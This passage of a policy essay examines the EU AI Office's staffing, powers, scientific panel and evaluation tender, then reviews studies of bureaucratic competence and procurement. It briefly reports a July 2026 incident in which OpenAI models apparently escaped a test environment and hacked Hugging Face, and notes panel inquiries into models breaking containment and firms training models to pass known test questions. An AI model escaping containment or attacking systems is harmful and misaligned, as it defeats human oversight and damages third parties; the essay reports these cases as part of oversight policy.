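The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a company's models by law, whereas CAISI and the British institute can test them only if the company agrees. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT). It opened in June 2024 but could not investigate or fine these companies until 2 August 2026, and it spent much of the time in between looking for people who understand the models.

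### From a letter to a fine

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Commission's new powers. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order its provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

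Investigations usually start with a formal request for information, and the office sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked providers about safety, security and outside testing. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

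The letters about training data need little technical skill, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary. Assessing safety is much harder. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the office needs a biologist who knows which steps an amateur would fail at, an engineer who can run thousands of questions through the model, and someone who can get past the model's refusals, because otherwise the test would miss what a persistent user could obtain. If the office then orders a remedy, its staff must know whether the remedy would work, and its lawyers must be able to defend the evidence in the EU's Court of Justice.

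The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for staff to start in 2027, describes ten kinds of technology specialist. They include people who can red-team models, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), audit companies, or forecast what AI will be able to do. The Commission expects to fill about 40 posts, including lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so it will probably hire only two or three specialists of each kind.

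Better experts would not remove every obstacle. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the report, the case was legally unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### Four kinds of employment

The Commission can staff the office in four ways. The terms below come from the EU's general staff rules, and those for contract agents also reflect the 2026 call. Salaries are approximate and before deductions.

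| Category | Pay | Maximum term | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | Graduate scale starting at roughly €6,000 a month | Until retirement | Regular promotion through the grades |
| Temporary agent | Same scale as officials | Usually six years | Little within the contract |
| Contract agent | Lower scale, starting at roughly €4,500 a month for graduates | One year at first, six in total | Little within the contract |
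| Seconded national expert | Salary from the home employer, plus an EU allowance | Usually four years | Depends on the home employer |

Temporary and contract agents must normally pass a competition to become permanent officials. The Commission also limits most people to seven years of non-permanent work in any twelve, so a contract agent who reaches the six-year limit cannot simply start again as a temporary agent.

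All the posts in the 2026 call are for contract agents, so the office is offering a lower pay scale and a fixed leaving date to the machine-learning engineers it finds hardest to recruit, while a policy official can stay until retirement. By Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, this gives engineers little reason to learn skills useful only at the Commission, such as turning a test result into evidence for a fine.

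Seconded experts bring knowledge from national regulators and universities, and they cost the Commission less. But an expert on loan from a ministry that also promotes a national AI company will have to go back there, as NISA's officials did.

Applicants for the contract posts must be EU citizens who know two EU languages. They must register in a recruitment database, fill in a separate form for the office, and pass a multiple-choice test on a computer. The British institute sets coding exercises instead. An invitation to the Commission's test does not guarantee a job offer.

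### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act. In June 2026, two years after the office was due to reach that number, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the Parliament that it had more than 140 staff. She said over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

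The AI Office has about 145 staff, according to the latest total, which a Commission official gave Dagens PS in August (*EU blir världens AI-polis*). Only about half of them enforce the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the compliance and safety units at 71 people combined. Most of the other units promote AI research and the use of AI in business and health care.

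Counts of the safety unit's staff vary slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in July, and the *New York Times* gave about 40 in September. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but that number is so close to the unit's existing size that it may be a count of current staff. The unit has more people than CAISI had in 2025, but well under half as many as the British institute has on its technical staff.

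### Two empty posts

The two most important technical posts, head of the AI safety unit and lead scientific adviser, stayed empty for a long time. The adviser's job is to help the office evaluate models. After 100 days, the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* complained that both posts were still vacant, although the American institute had recruited Paul Christiano in a similar time.

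The safety unit had no permanent head until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025, about 18 months after the office opened, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Lucilla Sioli, who ran the whole office, had been filling in. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long Commission career in telecoms policy, mobile roaming charges and technology funding, but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico. He can read a scientific paper and knows how the Commission works, which helps the unit get decisions through it, but he still needs other people to tell him whether a test of a frontier model is sound.

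The lead scientific adviser is the obvious person to do that. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, and the Commission still had no adviser a year later. By August 2026 it had named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The job had been vacant for about two years, including while the office helped prepare its code of practice for the most advanced models.

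The office did hire some strong specialists below that level. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, an Oxford researcher who was the safety unit's first employee; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But at least two people left the office for the British institute that year. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the summer of 2026.

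### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the office a panel of up to 60 independent experts. The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025 and asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience. Hundreds of people applied. The Commission announced its choices on 1 June 2026, and the experts serve renewable two-year terms.

The rules for the scientific panel call for at least one expert from every EU country and from the four European Free Trade Association countries, with no more than three from any country. At least 80% of the panel must come from these countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), who runs Voss's parliamentary office, blamed member states for insisting on these quotas and asked whether Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone with deep knowledge of frontier models. He wanted people who had tested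 such models from outside the companies that develop them.

The result is better than he feared. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 50 members from the quota countries and 10 from elsewhere, where the rules allow 12. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, an early partner of the British taskforce. No member is from Liechtenstein, so the Commission did not fill every national place. The quotas may still have kept out better candidates, whom only the Commission could identify.

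Panel members may not work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one during their term. They must publish a declaration of interests that also covers relevant circumstances of close relatives, and they may not take instructions from anyone. The hard cases will be experts whose employers test models under agreements with the companies that make them. These experts are likely to know the models best, and banning all of them would leave the panel with more people who have only read about frontier models.

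Abate's case raises a different question about independence, because he may be working for the office while also giving it independent advice. The Commission's list of panel members, updated on 5 November, still included him three months after news of his appointment as the office's scientific adviser.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, explains how it works:

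1. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
2. A simple majority must approve the alert, which takes 31 votes if all 60 members vote. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
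3. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or request safety measures. It may also classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties to assess dangers and report serious incidents.

The Commission may investigate after an alert, but the law does not require it to. Its main procedural duty is to inform the AI Board, a committee of member states, before it uses its powers. If a third of the panel's members agree (20 people on a full panel), it can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the office can refuse.

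The Commission's published accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert, but the panel has had some influence without one. On 9 October it held a special meeting about AI systems that had escaped human control. Its members then contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about every case in which a model had broken containment and what the companies had changed afterwards. When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, its members were still setting priorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

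### Buying €9 million of expertise

The office also buys technical help. In spring 2025 it announced a tender worth €9,080,000, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described. The Commission divided the work into six lots, so that bidders could compete for the parts they knew:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
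- sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democracy
- software for testing AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own

The lots average about €1.5 million each. In a notice headed *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked contractors to hold workshops with the office on how each kind of harm could happen and at what point a model would become too dangerous. They would then build tests that only the Commission could see. Secrecy matters because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer only those questions safely.

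Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. There seems to be no readily available account of how the Commission weighed price against quality, who won each lot, or what the contracts say about conflicts of interest. EU procurement law provides some protection by requiring the Commission to set its award criteria beforehand and publish the winners, and by allowing it to reject a bidder whose other interests could distort the work.

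Conflicts of interest are likely in this market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that very few independent evaluators can assess frontier models. The same few organisations could be working for AI companies, bidding for the Commission's contracts and employing members of its scientific panel at the same time. An organisation that wants another contract from OpenAI has a reason not to design a test that OpenAI's models will fail.

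When bids closed for its main technical purchase, the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser, the two people who should have been responsible for the science. It therefore had to specify the purchase and begin choosing among the bidders without them. It had some able specialists, but an intelligent customer also needs somebody senior enough to reject bad work. The office is better prepared to do that now. Its many cybersecurity specialists can probably evaluate the cyber lot well, but their expertise doesn't help much in judging a test of a model's skill at manipulation.

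Secret tests also make the office's own judgment more important, because outside scientists cannot check them for mistakes. The office could try each test on older models whose abilities are well known, and ask panel members with no link to the contractor to review it in confidence.

In July 2026 the AI Office consulted experts from 19 organisations on a scoring system for the outside evaluators that AI companies use. The system would score evaluators' expertise and their freedom from a company's financial and managerial influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission could use the same system to score its own contractors.

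### Slow hiring and short contracts

Applicants for permanent and contract jobs at the office can wait several months for a decision, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some take other work in the meantime. Recently advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so this is a good income in Brussels, but it is far less than AI companies pay. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales prevent the Commission from offering more. The office has no real equivalent of the British institute's technical allowances. The citizenship rule further reduces the number of candidates, and many of the Europeans who qualify have moved to the United States or London.

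The Commission has mostly answered with staff numbers and said less about pay or the months that candidates wait. Virkkunen pointed to the 140 staff and the technical backgrounds in the safety unit. Besides the 40 posts planned for 2027, the office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme for testing AI products under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Delescluse has said his unit is already talking to most providers of the most advanced models and can move on to formal measures if necessary. Voss wants over 200 people implementing the rules, and the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

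Panels and contracts could make up for some of this. A safety unit of about 40 cannot include a leading expert on every danger, and the panel adds 60 people whom the Commission could not have hired. A contractor can assemble a team of biologists for just a few months.

The argument from speed is weaker. Almost a year passed between the call for panel members and their appointment, and nearly six more months passed before they met in person. That is no faster than ordinary recruitment. Once the panel existed, though, it worked quickly, and its questions reached OpenAI and Anthropic within about six weeks of the October meeting.

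Most panel members have full-time jobs elsewhere, so they can suggest questions but are unlikely to spend weeks checking the answers. The staff must do that work. EU investigations of large technology companies have often taken several years, so contract agents who test a model could easily leave before the Commission has to defend its decision in court. A secret test will go out of date as models improve, and if the contractor has left, somebody inside the office must know how to rebuild it.

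Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain has asked the Commission for competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. Secure contracts may be the easiest to provide, because the Commission could hold a competition for permanent AI specialists on its existing pay scale. People hired through the 2026 call will instead start on one-year contracts, and according to the call, the posts depend on budgets the EU has not yet agreed.

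## What studies of many officials and purchases have measured

The EU's AI Office was set up only once, so nobody can find out how it would have done with permanent engineers instead of contract agents. The other cases have the same weakness. Routine government work is easier to study because governments make millions of purchases, run hundreds of programmes and replace thousands of head teachers. With that many examples, researchers can sometimes separate the effect of one official from other influences. Most of their results concern prices, roads and schools, so applying them to rare disasters requires further assumptions.

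### How much difference a buyer makes

In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), Best, Hjort and Szakonyi used records of about 16 million Russian government purchases from 2011 to 2016 to study how much prices depended on who did the buying. They looked only at off-the-shelf goods, such as boots and medicines, bought through online auctions. Each purchase involves an organisation that needs the goods, such as a school or a ministry, and a procurement officer who runs the auction. Some officers work for several organisations, and many change employers.

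Comparing officers' average prices would be misleading. An officer who pays a lot for boots might be bad at the job, or might work for a remote hospital that few suppliers want to serve. Best and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They sorted the goods into about 15,000 narrow categories, using the wording of the contracts, and adjusted prices for quantity, month, region and size of contract.
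2. They found about 65,000 occasions on which an organisation switched from one officer to another.
3. They rated both officers by the prices each was getting for other organisations at around that time.
4. They compared what the organisation paid in the weeks just before and just after the switch.

When an organisation switched from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best, the prices it paid fell by 18% on average. Switches in the opposite direction raised prices by a similar amount.

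A hospital's location stays the same when it changes its purchasing officer, so remoteness cannot explain a sudden fall in prices. The new officer's rating comes from purchases for other organisations, so nothing peculiar to the hospital can have affected it. The main remaining worry is that the hospital changed something else at the same time. If it had hired a better officer as part of improvements already under way, prices would have started to fall before the switch, but Best and colleagues found no such fall. They also considered whether organisations choose officers who suit them. In that case, a switch to a worse officer should raise prices by less than a switch to a better one lowers them, but the two changes were about equal.

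The method could still give the wrong answer if a new hospital director replaced the officer and renegotiated everything else in the same week. But to produce the overall result, this would have to happen all over Russia, and directors who hired officers with poor records elsewhere would have to make other things worse at the same time. That is hard to believe, so the 18% is probably close to the real effect of changing the officer.

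The study's best-known figure is less solid. Best and colleagues write that officers and organisations together explain 39% of the variation in prices, split about equally between them. That figure compares standard deviations. Variation is more usually measured by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and the share is then only about 15%. For medicines, where the researchers could match products almost exactly, their preferred method gives 20% instead of 39%. An earlier version of the paper, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2018), put the share at 60%. Buyers clearly matter, but estimates of how much have varied widely.

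Even the lower figures involve large sums. Best and colleagues calculate that Russia would save about $10 billion a year if its worst quarter of officers and organisations performed as well as those at the 75th percentile. Improving the officers alone would save about a third as much, or 4.6% of spending.

Officers who ran more auctions and those who specialised in particular products tended to pay less, attract more bidders and buy less often from wholesalers. Regional measures of corruption predicted very little. An officer who knows the product can tell which details matter. In one purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the officer disqualified a firm because its application left out the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids followed, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. British buyers made the opposite mistake in 2020, when they bought masks with ear loops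 and overlooked a detail that did matter.

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied purchases closer to a warhead factory than boots are, namely services and construction works bought by United States federal offices. Competent offices might receive easier contracts, so they used the deaths of certain employees, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its current contracts. If its contracts then go worse than those of similar offices, the loss of competence is a plausible cause. They found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations, and that the effects were statistically significant.

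This method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the office less competent. In a small team, grief and a month of confusion could delay a project even if the replacement were just as good. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A 2018 draft of *Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis and Iossa) estimated that if every federal bureau had been as competent as NASA, which was in the top tenth, contracts between 2010 and 2015 would have run 7.2 million fewer days late in total and renegotiations would have cost $13.5 billion less. This estimate extrapolates from the loss of individual employees to the transformation of whole agencies.

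The researchers' measure of competence also needs some care, because it relies on employees' views of their own workplaces. *Buyer Quality and Procurement Outcomes* (Iossa, Decarolis and colleagues, 2016), an exploratory version of the work, took the measure from a survey of federal employees. The best predictor of good purchasing was how well staff thought their unit cooperated, and cooperation remained important in the published study. People may simply cooperate more easily in offices where projects are already going well. But if cooperation does improve purchasing, a government may gain little by hiring one brilliant specialist into an office where staff work together badly.

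### Freedom, monitoring and rules

Rasul and Rogger (2013), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, surveyed managers in 63 Nigerian civil service organisations and measured how much of each of about 4,700 of their public projects was complete. They coded completion by hand from independent engineers' assessments. Completion rates were about 18% higher in organisations that gave officials one standard deviation more autonomy, and about 14% lower in those that relied one standard deviation more on incentives and monitoring.

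The result is interesting for Britain because, as Rasul and Rogger point out, Nigeria has largely kept the civil service structures it inherited from British rule. It also fits Pahlka's complaint about layers of procedure and Holmström and Milgrom's warning about rewarding what an employer can count. But it is a correlation, and ministers may give more freedom to organisations that already finish their roads and send more monitors to those that do not. Rasul and Rogger had no equivalent of the Russian switches or the American deaths to rule this out, so their study does not show what would happen if a government withdrew its monitors.

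The Russian data test Holmström and Milgrom's warning. Procurement officers' main duty is to get a low price, and they might do so by accepting late deliveries or bad goods. Best and colleagues checked this with an index of delays, cost overruns, renegotiations, complaints, cancelled contracts and substandard products. Officers who paid lower prices also did better on the index, with a correlation of 0.43. One reason may be that all the officers whose pay the researchers knew about earned flat salaries. A bonus for every rouble saved might have led to a different result.

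Best and colleagues also found that the effect of a rule depends on who applies it. For certain goods, Russia paid suppliers of foreign-made products only 85% of their winning bid. When the least effective quarter of officers applied this rule, prices fell by about 12%, even though it should have discouraged foreign suppliers and raised prices. Those officers had been attracting very few bidders, and the rule persuaded more local firms to compete. For the most effective quarter, prices fell by only 0.7%, and for some of the best officers they rose.

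That complicates the disagreement between Cummings and Pahlka over people and rules. A restriction that helps a weak buying team can be useless or harmful for a good one, so a government that improves its staff should expect to rewrite its rules too.

### Leaders, terms and turnover

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, critics blamed some of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's failures on its many political appointees. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) asked whether appointees did worse across the American federal government. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a grading scheme under President George W. Bush. Agencies and White House budget examiners jointly answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme and converted the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Results made up half the score, and purpose, planning and management made up the rest.

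Lewis collected scores for 614 programmes and the biographies of the people in charge of them. He compared their scores after allowing for the programme's type and budget and for some features of the agency:

| Characteristic of the person in charge | Difference in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee instead of career official | −5.6 | 2.1 |
| Fixed term of office | +11.2 | 3.7 |
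| Had worked in the same bureau before | +4.4 | 2.2 |
| Had worked in another federal department | +2.0 | 2.2 |
| Had managed in the private sector | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The first two rows come from one statistical model. The others come from a second, which uses details of officials' backgrounds instead of whether they were appointees or career officials. The true penalty for appointees is likely to be within about two standard errors of the estimate, which is a range of about 1 to 10 points. A gap of five or six points would move a programme from the 90th percentile to about the 95th.

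Career officials running these programmes had been in their jobs for 38 months on average, about twice as long as appointees. An additional ten months in the job was associated with a score 2 to 2.5 points higher. The benefit of more time in the job ran out after roughly seven to nine and a half years, close to the eight-year term at Naval Reactors, although few people in Lewis's data stayed that long. Experience in another department had no clear benefit. This weakens the case for generalists, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the benefit could be several points, and Lewis notes that presidents may give the hardest programmes to people with varied careers.

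The result for fixed terms is the largest in the table and is based on the fewest cases, about 40 programmes. It stayed at around 12 points when Lewis controlled for how long people had already served, so it is not simply an effect of long service. He suggests that a fixed term protects managers from presidential pressure. But Congress may give fixed terms to agencies that would do well anyway. The director of the National Science Foundation, for example, serves a six-year term, and the foundation ran some of the highest-scoring programmes. Lewis controlled for the fact that research programmes generally scored well, but he could not control for everything that sets such an agency apart.

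Appointees are not assigned to programmes at random, so Lewis tested whether they had received the harder ones and found no evidence that they had. However, the effects of tenure and of experience in the bureau became smaller and less certain when he allowed for differences between departments. The effect of having an appointee in charge disappeared when he used the programmes' overall grades, such as "adequate" or "effective", instead of their numerical scores.

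The scores may also have had a political bias. Programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, and a later conference paper, *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort*, cites several studies in which liberal agencies and programmes did worse in the reviews. Lewis expected any favouritism to benefit Bush's own appointees, so his estimate of the gap may be too small. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010), a follow-up covering 1,016 programmes, found lower scores under appointees who had come from the president's campaign or party than under other managers. A president could evidently avoid some of the damage by choosing appointees with other backgrounds.

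Some evidence also supports political control. In a 2023 paper in *Econometrica*, Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu compared the same American procurement officers under presidents of different parties. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% larger than average. The researchers suspected that these officers had lost some motivation. Officials who disagree with a president may work less hard, but if they are dismissed, the government also loses their expertise.

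In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) studied what can happen when a new government replaces many staff at once. They compared Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. A town where the party lost by half a percentage point should be very similar to one where it won by half a point, so the outcome is almost random. The method would fail if parties could manipulate close results, but the researchers found no sign of that in the distribution of votes.

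Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco found in *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption* that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher in towns with a new party in office. New mayors replaced head teachers and teachers as well as managers. Pupils in municipal schools then scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in tests. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores showed no such fall in local schools that the mayor did not control, so the change of party probably did not lower scores by disrupting the whole town. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), a replication, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in the calculations.

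The harm is small for each pupil, but it affects a whole town's schools and appeared within a year of the election. Brazilian mayors removed people for political reasons and may have chosen worse replacements. In Whitehall, people usually leave by choice and a department can fill their posts on merit, so the study does not show how much harm ordinary turnover does there. It is more relevant to American officials who lose their protection from dismissal under Schedule Policy/Career.

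None of this shows whether higher pay would attract better specialists. In a 2013 study, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested the effect of pay on recruitment of community development workers in rural Mexico. Recruitment sites were randomly assigned to advertise a salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants with better test results and more relevant experience, and they were no less interested in public service. This should somewhat reassure governments that worry technical allowances will attract people who care only about money. But the result may not apply to machine-learning researchers in Britain, who would still earn a fraction of a company salary even with an allowance.

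### What voters reward

Officials depend on ministers for money and staff, and ministers depend on voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on natural disasters, federal spending and election results in the United States from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Voters did not detectably reward spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent this way prevented about $15 of future damage.

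Half a percentage point can decide a close election, so presidents have good reason to be generous after a flood. The $15 estimate is much less certain than the voting results, because it depends on predicting damage that did not happen. It also describes a period when preparedness spending was very small, only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). The first few projects are probably the best, so a government that spent ten times as much could not expect the same return on every dollar.

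Voters may simply not know about prevention, rather than be indifferent to it. They can see relief arrive as a cheque or a truck, but few could say whether their county has strengthened a levee. Route Fifty describes a later study in *Political Behavior*, which found that opposition to long-term preparedness came mainly from lack of information or from mistaken beliefs about its advantages over relief. Personal experience of disasters mattered less. If that is right, publishing exercise results and inspection findings could create some of the missing political demand for prevention. But people answering a survey do not have to choose between a levee and a tax cut, so it is still unclear whether better-informed voters would change their votes.

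### Applying the results to rare disasters

The findings on purchasing are the easiest to apply, because governments buy protective suits, laboratories and reactors. The American results should carry over to complex projects if the competence that keeps an ordinary construction contract on schedule also helps with a nuclear one. The Russian results are harder to apply, because good buyers there got low prices largely by attracting more bidders. That helps little when a ministry can buy a submarine reactor from only one company, or when a health department is competing with every other government for the same masks, as in the spring of 2020.

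Procurement records also become less informative as the purchases become more unusual. The Russian figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a promotion panel has an officer's average result over *n* purchases. The share of the officer's apparent advantage that reflects the officer, and not luck, is about:

share = (n × A) ÷ (n × A + B)

A is the variation in officers' true effects, about 0.07 in the Russian data, and B is the variation left over in individual prices. If the panel can adjust for the product, the quantity, the region, the size of the contract and the organisation, B is about 0.18, and ten purchases give a share of about 80%. If it can adjust only for the product and the month, B is nearly 1.6 and the share falls to about 30%. The calculation treats purchases as independent, so it overstates how reliable the record is.

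Ten contracts can reveal a good deal about an official who buys boots, because there are thousands of similar purchases to compare them with. The official responsible for a reactor core factory may manage only one such project in a career, and no other factory is similar enough for a fair comparison. A panel judging that official's work needs experts who can examine the decisions directly.

Lewis's results support appointing leaders who know their bureau and keeping them in post. They apply to rare disasters only if the qualities that raise a programme's score also make it safer. Planning, clear goals and sound accounts should help a little. But Britain had a pandemic strategy, a stockpile and a series of exercises before 2020, and might have scored quite well on a yes-or-no questionnaire about its preparations. Its plan for a new disease assumed 200 deaths, and an assessor would have needed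 to know some epidemiology to question that figure.

The Brazilian finding applies to prevention work only if staff there, like teachers and head teachers, have knowledge that is hard to replace. This seems likely for a reactor inspector who knows one plant, but less obvious for AI testing, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Losing experienced inspectors could do even more damage than losing school staff, because a school's test results fall within a year and somebody notices, while a weakened inspection team can go on reporting no problems.

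The Nigerian result is the most dangerous to apply to high-consequence technology. Anyone can see whether an official given more freedom to build a road has built it, but an official given more freedom to prevent a meltdown may produce nothing visible for thirty years. More autonomy makes sense in such work only if officials care about the risk without supervision, or if people who understand the field still check what they do. On the submarine *Hampton*, for example, an inspection caught sailors forging the reactor log.

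All the studies of performance also measure averages, but preventing disasters depends on rare extremes. If a Russian purchasing officer cut prices by 18% by buying everything from one cheap factory, the data would show good prices and no delays until the year that factory closed. An official who paid more to keep a second supplier open would look worse in every year except that one.
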